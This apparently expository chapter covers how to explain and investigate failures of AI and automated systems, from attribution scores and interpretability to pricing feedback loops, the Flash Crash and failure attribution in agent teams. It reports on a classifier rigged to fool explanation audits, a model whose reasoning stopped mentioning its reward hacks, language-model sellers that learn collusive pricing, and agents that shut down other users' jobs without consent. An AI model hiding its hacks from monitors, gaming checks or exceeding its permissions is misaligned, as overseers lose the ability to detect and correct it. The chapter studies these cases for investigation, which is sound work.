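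The scores depend on choices that users may not notice. Suppose a model estimates fire risk by multiplying dryness by wind. Today dryness is 2 and wind is 3, so the risk is 6. The table shows three ways to score the two inputs.

| Method | Dryness | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in risk if this input goes up by one | 3 | 2 |
| Shapley value, compared with a day when both are 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley value, compared with a day when both are 1 | 2 | 3 |

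All three calculations are correct, but one puts dryness ahead, one level and one behind. This model is simple enough for anyone to see that the calculations measure different things, but users of a large model see only the scores. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that popular explanation methods often differed on which inputs mattered most, and that practitioners had no principled way to resolve the differences.

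A dishonest developer can also exploit these methods, as Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). They built a classifier that discriminated by race on real data. The altered copies of the data that LIME and SHAP create often look unrealistic, so the classifier could detect them and give harmless outputs instead. The resulting explanations made the classifier look fair.

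Even an accurate attribution score does not show what happens between input and output. For the Uber classifier, attribution might have shown which lidar points favoured "bicycle" at one moment and "unknown object" at the next. That could have given engineers a useful lead, such as the spokes of a wheel, but it would not have revealed the rule the network was applying.

### Tracing what happens inside

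Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find that rule by examining the network itself. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a detailed attempt, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They replaced parts of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku with an approximate copy whose units were easier to interpret, then traced which units influenced which others as the model responded to a prompt.

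In one experiment, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found a group of units that represented Texas and activated units for the answer, Austin. To test this, they suppressed the Texas units and activated the ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is fault injection applied to the inside of a model. It is stronger evidence than an attribution score because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the predicted effect.

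The method has serious limits for investigating failures. The researchers said it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The copy only approximates the original model, so some of what it shows may not happen in the original. Understanding even a short prompt could take a person hours, while an AI agent may read hundreds of pages before it makes a mistake. These figures are from early 2025, and other researchers may well have improved on them, but companies now use much larger models than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

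The study also compared the model's calculations with its explanation of them. When the model added 36 and 59, one group of units estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

### What a model writes about its reasoning

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is the most convenient source for an investigator because it is in plain language and needs no special tools. On hard problems, a model may also need the written steps to reach the answer, in which case they are part of the process that produced the answer and not just an explanation added afterwards.

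A model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when it saw the hint, the hint had probably influenced it. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

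Training can make this worse. In October 2026, Google reported on a small training run in which it had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the signs reflect the actual number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and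 safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

An engineer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the model was improving. Written reasoning is therefore more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If a model writes that it is going to cheat on a test, engineers have good reason to investigate, but they can't infer much if it doesn't write this, especially when they don't know how the company trained it.

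### Is it a double standard?

Some philosophers think people ask too much of these explanations. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics of AI apply a double standard. An appeal court cannot inspect the neurons behind a judge's decision and does not ask to. It accepts an account of what the judge believed and was trying to achieve. Zerilli and colleagues thought people expect more from machines partly because people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. In their view, the kind of explanation people give for their own decisions should usually be enough for machines too.

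Psychologists have good evidence that people's accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a well-known example in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. This looks a lot like what the models did when they used a hint and didn't mention it.

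Investigators can also copy a model, run it again and change one detail at a time, which they can't do with a person. In a 2004 study of hiring in the United States, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out nearly 5,000 invented applications and found that those with typically white names got about 50 per cent more replies than those with typically Black names. This was strong evidence of discrimination in general, but it could not show why a particular employer had turned down a particular applicant. If a model had rejected the applicant, an investigator could submit the same application with only the name changed and see whether the result was different. Similarly, in the Uber case, Volvo could simulate 20 versions of the crash with its braking software switched on, but nobody could test whether the operator would have looked up in time if a colleague had been sitting next to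 her.

To copy and re-run a model, investigators need access to the exact version, which the company may have kept secret or deleted. They also need the original inputs, and sometimes the batch and the stored results. Some language models can detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently. Engineers can copy and re-run ordinary software too, so this ability makes a model easier to examine than a person or an organisation, but not than the program it replaced.

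There are also reasons to demand more explanation from a model than from a person. A judge with a strange prejudice affects the cases in one courtroom, but if thousands of companies use the same model, its mistakes occur in all of them. Everyday explanations also work partly because people resemble one another. If a driver says that she mistook a cyclist for a shadow, other people have a fair idea of when this could happen again and whether it was careless, but they can't judge either from a model's label "unknown object". A model also can't take the blame or pay compensation, though that is a question about the people responsible for it, not about how well they can explain it.

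How much explanation is enough seems to depend on its purpose. The NTSB explained the operator's behaviour as automation complacency, a generalisation about how people behave that leaves out what went on in her brain. The equivalent for the classifier would be a finding that it often switches labels when somebody pushes a bicycle across a dark road. Uber could have established this by running the classifier on thousands of similar scenes, and the finding would have been enough to decide whether the car should drive at night. Engineers who wanted to retrain the classifier to stop switching might have needed to know more.

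## Programs with different owners that react to one another

Engineers may be able to explain every decision a program makes and still not know what will happen when a competitor's program reacts to it. Markets are a good place to study this problem because companies have used programs to trade and set prices for decades, and these programs range from one-line formulas to language models.

### Two fixed rules

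In spring 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Eisen writes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives the other's price as $2,198,177.95.

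Each new copy belonged to a seller whose software calculated its price from the other's. The seller profnath charged 99.83 per cent of bordeebook's price, and bordeebook charged 127 per cent of profnath's, as The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) explains. Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon* quotes Eisen's more exact figure for the second multiplier, 1.270589. Each round of updates therefore multiplied both prices by the same factor:

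0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a price of $100 reaches $23.7 million after about 52 rounds. The formula also fits the recorded prices closely. Starting from $2,198,177.95, ten rounds give a price within about $100 of the $23,698,655.93 recorded on 18 April, when profnath noticed and stepped in.

The two multipliers fully explain the price, but not why the sellers chose them. Profnath presumably wanted to offer the cheapest new copy. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it had to charge more than profnath. Sellers commonly used pricing rules like these. *Robo-pricing gone wrong* (Hern, 2012) quotes a Financial Times report that Amazon sellers could use software to keep their prices, for example, $1 below their rivals'.

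Whether two such rules are safe together depends on the product of their multipliers. Prices fall if the product is below one and rise without limit if it is above one. Given profnath's rule, any markup above 0.17 per cent by the other seller would have made the prices climb. Neither seller could have learned this from its own rule alone, but an upper price limit in either program would have stopped the climb.

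### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell more than 600 points in about ten minutes, then recovered most of the loss within minutes. *Large-Scale Complex IT Systems* reports that some shares briefly traded for a penny and others for more than $100,000.

The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint explanation that September. It began with an investment company that wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, contracts that follow an index of 500 large US companies. The company used a program that sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The regulators then described this sequence:

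1. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. These firms don't hold contracts for long, so they soon began to sell too.
2. Few other buyers were left, so the high-frequency traders sold to one another. In one period of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but altogether bought only about 200 more than they sold.
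3. This trading raised the volume, and the selling program responded by selling faster.
4. Other traders who profit from price differences between markets carried the fall over to shares.
5. At 2:45:28 p.m. the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and the price of the futures began to recover.

The third step is a feedback loop. If volume rises from 10,000 to 30,000 contracts a minute, a program with the 9 per cent rule increases its sales from 900 to 2,700, even if no new buyer arrives. The rule uses volume as a sign of demand, which is usually reasonable but fails when the same contracts keep changing hands.

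Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*). Others soon questioned how much the selling program had mattered. By the regulators' count, it had sold only about 35,000 contracts before the pause. It sold the rest under the same rule while prices were recovering, so the rule alone can't explain the crash; the state of the market at the time also mattered. Nanex, a company that analyses market data, studied the program's trades and argued that it had mostly waited for buyers instead of forcing the price down.

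Academic researchers later revised other parts of the account. *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market* (2017), by Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, compared that afternoon with the three days before and found that the most active high-frequency traders had not changed their trading pattern when prices fell. If so, their programs behaved as usual but had a different effect because the market had changed. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, emphasised a breakdown of the trading that normally keeps prices aligned across markets.

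In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. US authorities accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. They said he had contributed to the crash by using a program to keep large sell orders just above the market price that day. The regulators' 2010 report had not mentioned him. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home detention.

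His plea established that he had manipulated the market over several years, not that he had caused the crash. According to prosecutors, he switched off the program a few minutes before the steepest part of the fall. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin examined detailed order data in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017) and thought it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash. They blamed market conditions together with the large sale, which is close to the original explanation.

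None of these accounts depends on machine learning. The explanation stayed in dispute because nobody could rerun the afternoon's trading with one seller removed. That would have required every firm's programs as they were that day. But the firms were competitors, and, as *Large-Scale Complex IT Systems* points out, each guarded its information and could change its system without consulting the others.

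### Programs that learn to set prices

People wrote the rules that the programs followed in the book and futures examples, but programs can also learn their own. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market. They found that the programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating with one another or being told to charge more.

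The market has two sellers of similar products, each with a cost of 1 per unit. At the competitive price, about 1.47, neither seller can earn more by changing only its own price. A monopolist who owned both would charge 1.92. The table gives profits per period, calculated from the market's demand formula.

| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
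| Both charge 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| A cuts to 1.66, B stays at 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |

If both charge 1.92, A can gain about 7 by cutting its price for one period. If B doesn't react, the cut is profitable. If B responds so that both earn only the competitive profit in the next period, A loses about 11 and would have earned more by not cutting its price. Economists therefore distinguish collusion, where the threat of punishment keeps prices high, from prices that are high for some other reason.

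A Q-learning program keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from each possible price in each situation. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one, less often as it learns. In the main version of the experiment, each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the last period's prices, so its table covered 225 situations (15 × 15) and held 3,375 estimates. Anyone can read the finished table, but the estimates in it don't show why the prices are high.

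To find the reason, Calvano and colleagues let the programs finish learning and then forced one to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price too. Prices stayed low for a few periods and then gradually returned to their earlier level.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) made this test more precise. Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one seller to cut its price in one copy, and used the same random numbers in both, so that any difference came from the cut. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced to cut to 1.63. If the rival also charges 1.63 in the next period, its response is 1.0. A seller that only maximises its current profit would also lower its price somewhat, with a response of 0.29 to 0.44, so only a larger response counts as punishment. The Q-learning programs had a response of 1.3, and the program that made the cut lost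 money by it.

The same test had a different result in a simulated asset market. Q-learning programs there also held back from aggressive trading, as members of a cartel might, but when one traded more aggressively, its rival did not react and the deviation was profitable. The programs had stopped trading aggressively because random noise made it look unprofitable early on. Someone who saw only the profits could easily have called both cases collusion.

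Critics doubt that the pricing result carries over to real markets, partly because learning takes so long. Tran and Yu's Q-learning programs needed millions of periods. A shop that changed its prices every hour would take 114 years to complete one million periods. Companies could train a program in a simulation first, but it would learn to respond to simulated rivals, which may behave differently from real ones.

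The result may also depend on the learning method. John Asker and colleagues found that programs priced much more competitively if they also updated their estimates for prices they had not tried. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the difference came from how the programs explored, and that programs which explore at random do learn genuine collusion.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven other learning methods against each other and themselves. Prices ended near the competitive level in 20 of the 21 pairings without a method called UCB. When UCB competed against itself, prices stayed near the maximum. Overall, the results are good evidence that learning programs don't generally collude, but they don't refute Calvano and colleagues. The seven methods did not include Q-learning,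 and the cheapest seller in this market got every customer, which gives sellers a stronger incentive to undercut.

### Language models that set prices

One of these objections doesn't apply to language models, because they don't need a long training period in each market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 into the market from the table above for 300 periods at a time. In each period, each copy received up to 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, along with notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention cooperation or retaliation.

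The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. The first prompt included an instruction not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The second included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts, but they were much higher with the first, and profits were close to a monopolist's. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt, and the average price was 1.79.

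To find out why, Fish and colleagues read the models' notes, some of which warned against starting a price war. Because a model's written reasoning can be misleading, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced the model's notes with such a warning, and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, roughly a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Notes about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. So the notes influenced prices, but the effect was small, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original notes mentioned price wars.

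Fish and colleagues also found that a model tended to lower its price after its rival did, which they took as consistent with punishment. Tran and Yu saw the same pattern in a model that had no reason to punish, because they had told it to care only about current profit. When they forced price cuts on nine language models or model versions, only GPT-5.2 punished. It matched a 10 per cent cut in full, but its prices reached a cartel-like level in only two of eight runs. These runs were much shorter than those of Fish and colleagues, and prices in two of them were still falling at the end, which may explain some of the difference in results.

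Most of the other models charged high prices for a less strategic reason. When Tran and Yu multiplied the currency unit by ten, which should make no difference to a seller, the relative price level changed in six of seven cases. These models apparently relied more on the numbers they were shown than on the market. Several also wrote about price wars or retaliation but never retaliated.

In their clearest example, Tran and Yu trained one small model against a rival that copied its last price, and another against a rival that often cheated. When each model then met a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. In the first pair, the rival did not punish a 10 per cent price cut, and the cut was profitable. In the second, the rival matched the cut, and the cut lost money. An observer could not have distinguished the two pairs even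 with complete price records. The second result was fragile, since only four of nine training runs produced a pair that punished cheating.

The prices also depend on how a company sets up the model. In one of Bichler and colleagues' set-ups, models that received the raw price history and chose a new price every period kept prices high. In another, models received only summaries and chose a range of prices, with a probability for each, every 25 periods. Their prices moved towards the competitive level. An investigator who knew the model and the prompt but not these details could predict the wrong outcome.

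Differences between competitors also matter. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments, mainly with the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" models to care about long-run profit.

| Competitors | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data about its rival | 7% |
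| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Mixing models of different sizes did not help customers, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices.

Keppo and colleagues did not try to identify how the models sustained high prices. They argued that high prices harm customers whatever the mechanism, and that competition authorities can't observe what executives are thinking either. These are good reasons to measure prices first, but the choice of remedy depends on the mechanism. If the threat of punishment keeps prices high, an authority might limit how quickly sellers can see and respond to each other's price cuts. Such a limit would do little if a model charges too much because it is anchored on a number in its prompt.

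### Evidence from real markets

Earlier research cited in *Institutional AI* (2026) found that programs that react to rivals' prices were widespread on Amazon's marketplace. Fish and colleagues mention that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand platform Xianyu have adopted generative AI tools for pricing. But Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such uses were too recent to have produced large-scale public data. The studies described here all tested language models in simulated markets.

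The best-known field study, by Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024), concerns older software. It examined German petrol stations and, as Keppo and colleagues summarise it, found that margins rose only when all the local competitors used pricing algorithms. This would be expected if the programs learned to avoid undercutting each other. But the researchers had to use sudden changes in pricing to infer which stations used such software. They also couldn't force a station to cut its price to see whether its neighbour would retaliate.

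Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues in which markups grew faster at companies that adopted AI pricing. This is weaker evidence of collusion, because a company can also raise its markup by learning more about its own customers.

Regulators could force price cuts on copies of a company's program, but they would also need its competitors' programs or good substitutes. Ideally, the copies would also behave alike. When Tran and Yu ran two copies without forcing a cut, the copies agreed in 94 to 98 per cent of calls on the researchers' own servers, but in only 23 to 45 per cent through OpenAI's public interface. The test still works when the copies agree less often, but it needs more runs to separate the effect of a cut from chance.

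### Agents that share a resource

Agents with different owners also interact outside markets, for example when several people's assistants use the same calendar. The usual worry there is that they will cooperate too little. In 77 simulated scenarios, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served all the users with a group of agents that each served one user and could message one another. The users had different goals, unlike the users of agents that work as a team on a common task.

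The scenarios covered four settings:

- Researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs.
- Programmers' agents had to get corrections into a shared program before a deadline, without enough time to test them all.
- Patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, which had to move routine patients to make room.
- Personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip in which one user had a special request.

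The table gives results for two Anthropic models in the first three settings. The budget and corrections figures are percentages of the best achievable value. The clinic figures are the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
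|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Corrections | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, a single agent fulfilled the special request about twice as often as separate agents did.

The reasons differed between settings. In the computing-budget setting, many agents did nothing. As the group grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models instead stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, though these runs usually scored higher overall.

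At the clinic, Opus 5 agents often had the information they needed but didn't act on it. In scenarios where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, at least one agent eventually had all of them for 80 per cent of the patients who missed their deadline. The agents did better when they couldn't message each other but could still read shared patient notes. Their success rate was 81 per cent, compared with 69.5 per cent in the same scenarios with messaging.

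Paliskara and colleagues tested some of these explanations by changing one thing and running the scenario again. In the personal assistant setting, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but in a third to a half of cases the message had not reached it by the time it ordered. The researchers took runs that had failed and repeated them in three ways:

| Change | Opus 5, request fulfilled | Sonnet 5, request fulfilled |
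|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

The first row shows that many failures disappeared without any change. An engineer who added a lead agent after one failure and saw the next run succeed could therefore easily have credited the lead agent by mistake. The comparison supports the explanation that many of the failures happened because agents ordered too early.

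In the computing setting, by contrast, a lead agent helped a lot. When it was told to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight agents did better than the single agent. At the clinic, stricter instructions to book urgent patients the same day raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents to 95 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for a single agent without those instructions. So some of the original gap came from the agents' instructions, and separate agents don't have to perform worse than a single one.

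The researchers designed the scenarios so that users' requests would conflict, so the results don't measure how often such failures happen in practice. Using a single agent for everyone isn't always an option either. Competing companies may not want to share their plans with it, and if competing sellers let one agent set all their prices to maximise their joint profit, it would charge the monopoly price.

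## Teams of AI agents, and finding which one caused a failure

Agents can also fail together when they all work for one owner towards the same goal. One agent's mistake can spread to the others, and a task can go undone because no agent was assigned to it.

### How an error travels through a team

In a common design, a coordinating agent splits a task into parts and gives each part to a worker agent. Each agent has its own context, the text its model can read when choosing the next action. An agent can't see another agent's context, so it gets information from other agents only through messages or shared files. Some teams also have an agent that checks the others' work.

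Suppose a company asks such a team how much it refunded to customers last quarter, in euros.

| Step | Agent | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinator | Asks the researcher to find the refunds, the programmer to add them up and the checker to verify the total |
| 2 | Researcher | Opens the right file, overlooks a note that the amounts are in dollars, and passes on a list of refunds "in euros" |
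| 3 | Programmer | Writes a program to add up the list, which crashes on an empty row |
| 4 | Programmer | Fixes the crash and gets 48,200 |
| 5 | Checker | Runs the program again, gets 48,200 and approves the total |
| 6 | Coordinator | Tells the company that it refunded €48,200 |

The wrong answer appears at step 6, but the coordinator only repeated a number it had received. The only error message came at step 3, and the programmer fixed that fault one step later. The mistake that mattered was at step 2. It caused no error message, and no agent opened the original file after that. The checker confirmed the arithmetic, and whether it should have done more depends on what "verify" meant in the coordinator's request.

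### What goes wrong in agent teams

The best-known classification of such failures is MAST, which Mert Cemri and colleagues introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they analysed more than 200 traces, or records of runs, from seven agent frameworks. They identified 14 types of failure in three categories:

- **System design.** For example, an agent repeats steps it has already done, or loses part of the conversation.
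- **Coordination between agents.** An agent ignores what another has told it, or the team drifts away from its task.
- **Verification.** Nobody checks the result, or the check is wrong or incomplete.

The checker's approval in the refund example would count as a verification failure. The researcher's misreading does not clearly fit any category in the scheme, because an agent working alone could have made the same mistake.

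Three annotators who independently labelled 15 traces reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Cemri and colleagues then used a language model to label more traces. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) cites their finding that the model matched expert labels 94 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. Kappa is lower because most types of failure are absent from most traces, which makes chance agreement common. The two figures imply that it would be about 74 per cent.

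There are two sets of figures for how often coordination is to blame. An early version of the study attributed 37 per cent of failures to coordination, 42 per cent to system design and 21 per cent to verification. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) counted coordination failures in 53.3 per cent of the 1,642 traces in the released data, design failures in 58.1 per cent and verification failures in 55.2 per cent. The early figures add up to 100 per cent because they divide all failures among the three categories, whereas the later figures can count one trace in all three.

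The later figures also show that at least two thirds of the traces with a coordination failure had another kind of failure as well. Of all traces, 75.3 per cent had some failure and 58.1 per cent had a design failure, so at most 17.2 per cent can have had only a coordination failure. These data therefore do not show that coordination causes half of all failures.

MAST also covers only part of the failures that occur in practice. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that came up as people built and maintained agent systems on GitHub, a site where developers share code. About 63 per cent of them belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST.

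### Finding the decisive error

An engineer who has to repair a team needs to know more than the type of failure. Failure attribution means finding which agent, and which step, made a task fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave it a definition that most later work has adopted:

1. Take a failed run and one mistake in it.
2. Keep everything before the mistake, replace the mistake with a correct action, and adjust the later actions accordingly.
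3. If the run now succeeds, the mistake is a decisive error.
4. If a run has several decisive errors, choose the earliest.

This is the but-for test with a rule for breaking ties. In the refund example, the team would have given the right answer if the researcher had noticed the currency, or if the checker had opened the file. Both steps pass the test, and the fourth rule breaks the tie by selecting the researcher's.

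Zhang and colleagues also built a benchmark, Who&When, from 184 failed runs by 127 agent systems, one built by hand and the rest generated by an algorithm. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs, about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their first labels.

The researchers then gave the same job to GPT-4o. When it read the whole transcript at once, it named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases. It was better at finding the exact step when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, but it succeeded in only 14.2 per cent of cases. On the longest transcripts, of 93 to 130 steps, the accuracy of every method they tried was close to zero for finding the exact step.

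Scores have improved a lot since then. The table shows the percentages of correct answers collected by Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. EMFA is their method, and CHIEF is another from 2026.

| Method | Hand-built system: agent | Hand-built system: step | Generated systems: agent | Generated systems: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
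| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Whole transcript at once | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| One step at a time | 34.3 | 6.9 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| CHIEF | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| EMFA | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

EMFA starts at the step where the failure became visible and works backwards through the information that step relied on. A language model then works forwards, noting where an error enters, where an agent passes it on, and where it is corrected. EMFA separately looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. This leaves at most four possible causes, and the model judges whether fixing each one would have made the run succeed.

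In the refund example, this procedure should rule out the crash at step 3 as the cause, because the programmer corrected it, and treat step 6 as a symptom. When Liao and colleagues removed the part that traces errors, the score for identifying the exact step at fault in the hand-built system fell from 32.8 to 1.7 per cent.

EMFA still identifies the wrong step in two thirds of the hand-built system's failures. It ran on GPT-4o, an old model, but replacing that with any of three newer open models did not improve the results. An engineer may not need the exact step, though. In *DeFA* (2026), newer models that read one step at a time found the exact step in 22 to 27 per cent of cases and came within three steps in about 60 per cent. Coming within three steps is easier in a short transcript, and 126 of the 184 transcripts have no more than about ten steps.

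### Runs without a single decisive error

The definition assumes that correcting one mistake can make the run succeed. Suppose the researcher overlooks the currency and the programmer also leaves out September. Either mistake alone would make the total wrong, so the run still fails if engineers correct only one, and neither mistake is decisive under the definition. The but-for test had the same problem with the website whose database and login service both failed.

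The result also depends on how one reads the second step of the definition. Zhang and colleagues say the later actions are adjusted "to ensure correctness". If this is taken literally, correcting the researcher's step would also correct the programmer's, and the researcher would get all the blame. Liao and colleagues instead let the run continue from the corrected step.

| How two mistakes combine | If later agents act as before | If later actions are corrected too |
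|---|---|---|
| The failure needs both | Both are decisive, and the label goes to the earlier | The same |
| Either is enough | Neither is decisive | Only the earlier is decisive |

The original refund example belongs in the first row because both the researcher's misreading and the checker's approval were necessary to produce the wrong answer. The researcher gets the label only because it acted first. If the checker approves totals in every run without opening the source, fixing the checker could prevent many more failures.

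*Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines a decisive step only for runs that a single correction could fix. *FALAT* (2026) offers a more general definition, the smallest set of steps that, if corrected together, would produce the right result. This definition handles the case with the missing September, much as Halpern's 2015 definition of causation would. But the paper mostly considers single steps, because the benchmarks label only one.

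Failed runs without a decisive step may be common. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failures of single agents that handled requests from simulated airline and shop customers. They looked for the first change to the database that made the correct outcome impossible, and found one in 66 cases, or 11 per cent. In most of the other cases, the agent had given up while it could still have completed the task. The criterion was strict and the study did not cover teams, so the share of failures with a decisive step could well be higher for teams.

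Somebody still has to label such runs for a benchmark, and labellers usually mark the point where the agent gave up, which is near the end. On the data that Naagarajan and Streif examined, a rule that always named the last step was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time without reading the run. On the failures that replay could confirm, the same rule was close to chance. A high score can therefore mean very little unless it is compared with the score from this rule.

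Experts also disagree about which steps were mistakes. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to a failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16 per cent, and only one expert marked 56 per cent. In the refund example, an expert who thinks a coordinator should always ask about the currency would mark step 1, while another might consider the request clear enough.

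In and colleagues concluded that language models are better at attribution than earlier benchmarks suggested, because those benchmarks counted reasonable answers as wrong. They asked each model several times and compared its ranking of suspicious steps with the experts' ranking. On the hand-built system, the best single model scored 0.44, well above the 0.13 expected from random guessing but far below the 1 that a perfect match would score.

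Researchers can avoid arguments about labels by creating the failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro*, a larger benchmark, contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injecting an error at a known point. *AgenTracer* uses injected errors and replayed runs to train a small specialised model for attribution. But the mistakes researchers inject may differ from those agents make by themselves, and according to *DeFA*, some runs in *Who&When Pro* still have several acceptable answers.

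Finding the cause of a failure seems to be harder with a team of agents than with a single agent. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left the new benchmark's single-agent runs out of its tests because attribution on them was "nearly saturated".

### Diffusion of responsibility

Sometimes every agent does its own part, but the team fails because none of them did something that was needed. In the 1960s, John Darley and Bibb Latané studied how people tend to do less about an emergency when others are present, which psychologists call "diffusion of responsibility". In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in teams of AI agents.

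In the main experiment, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

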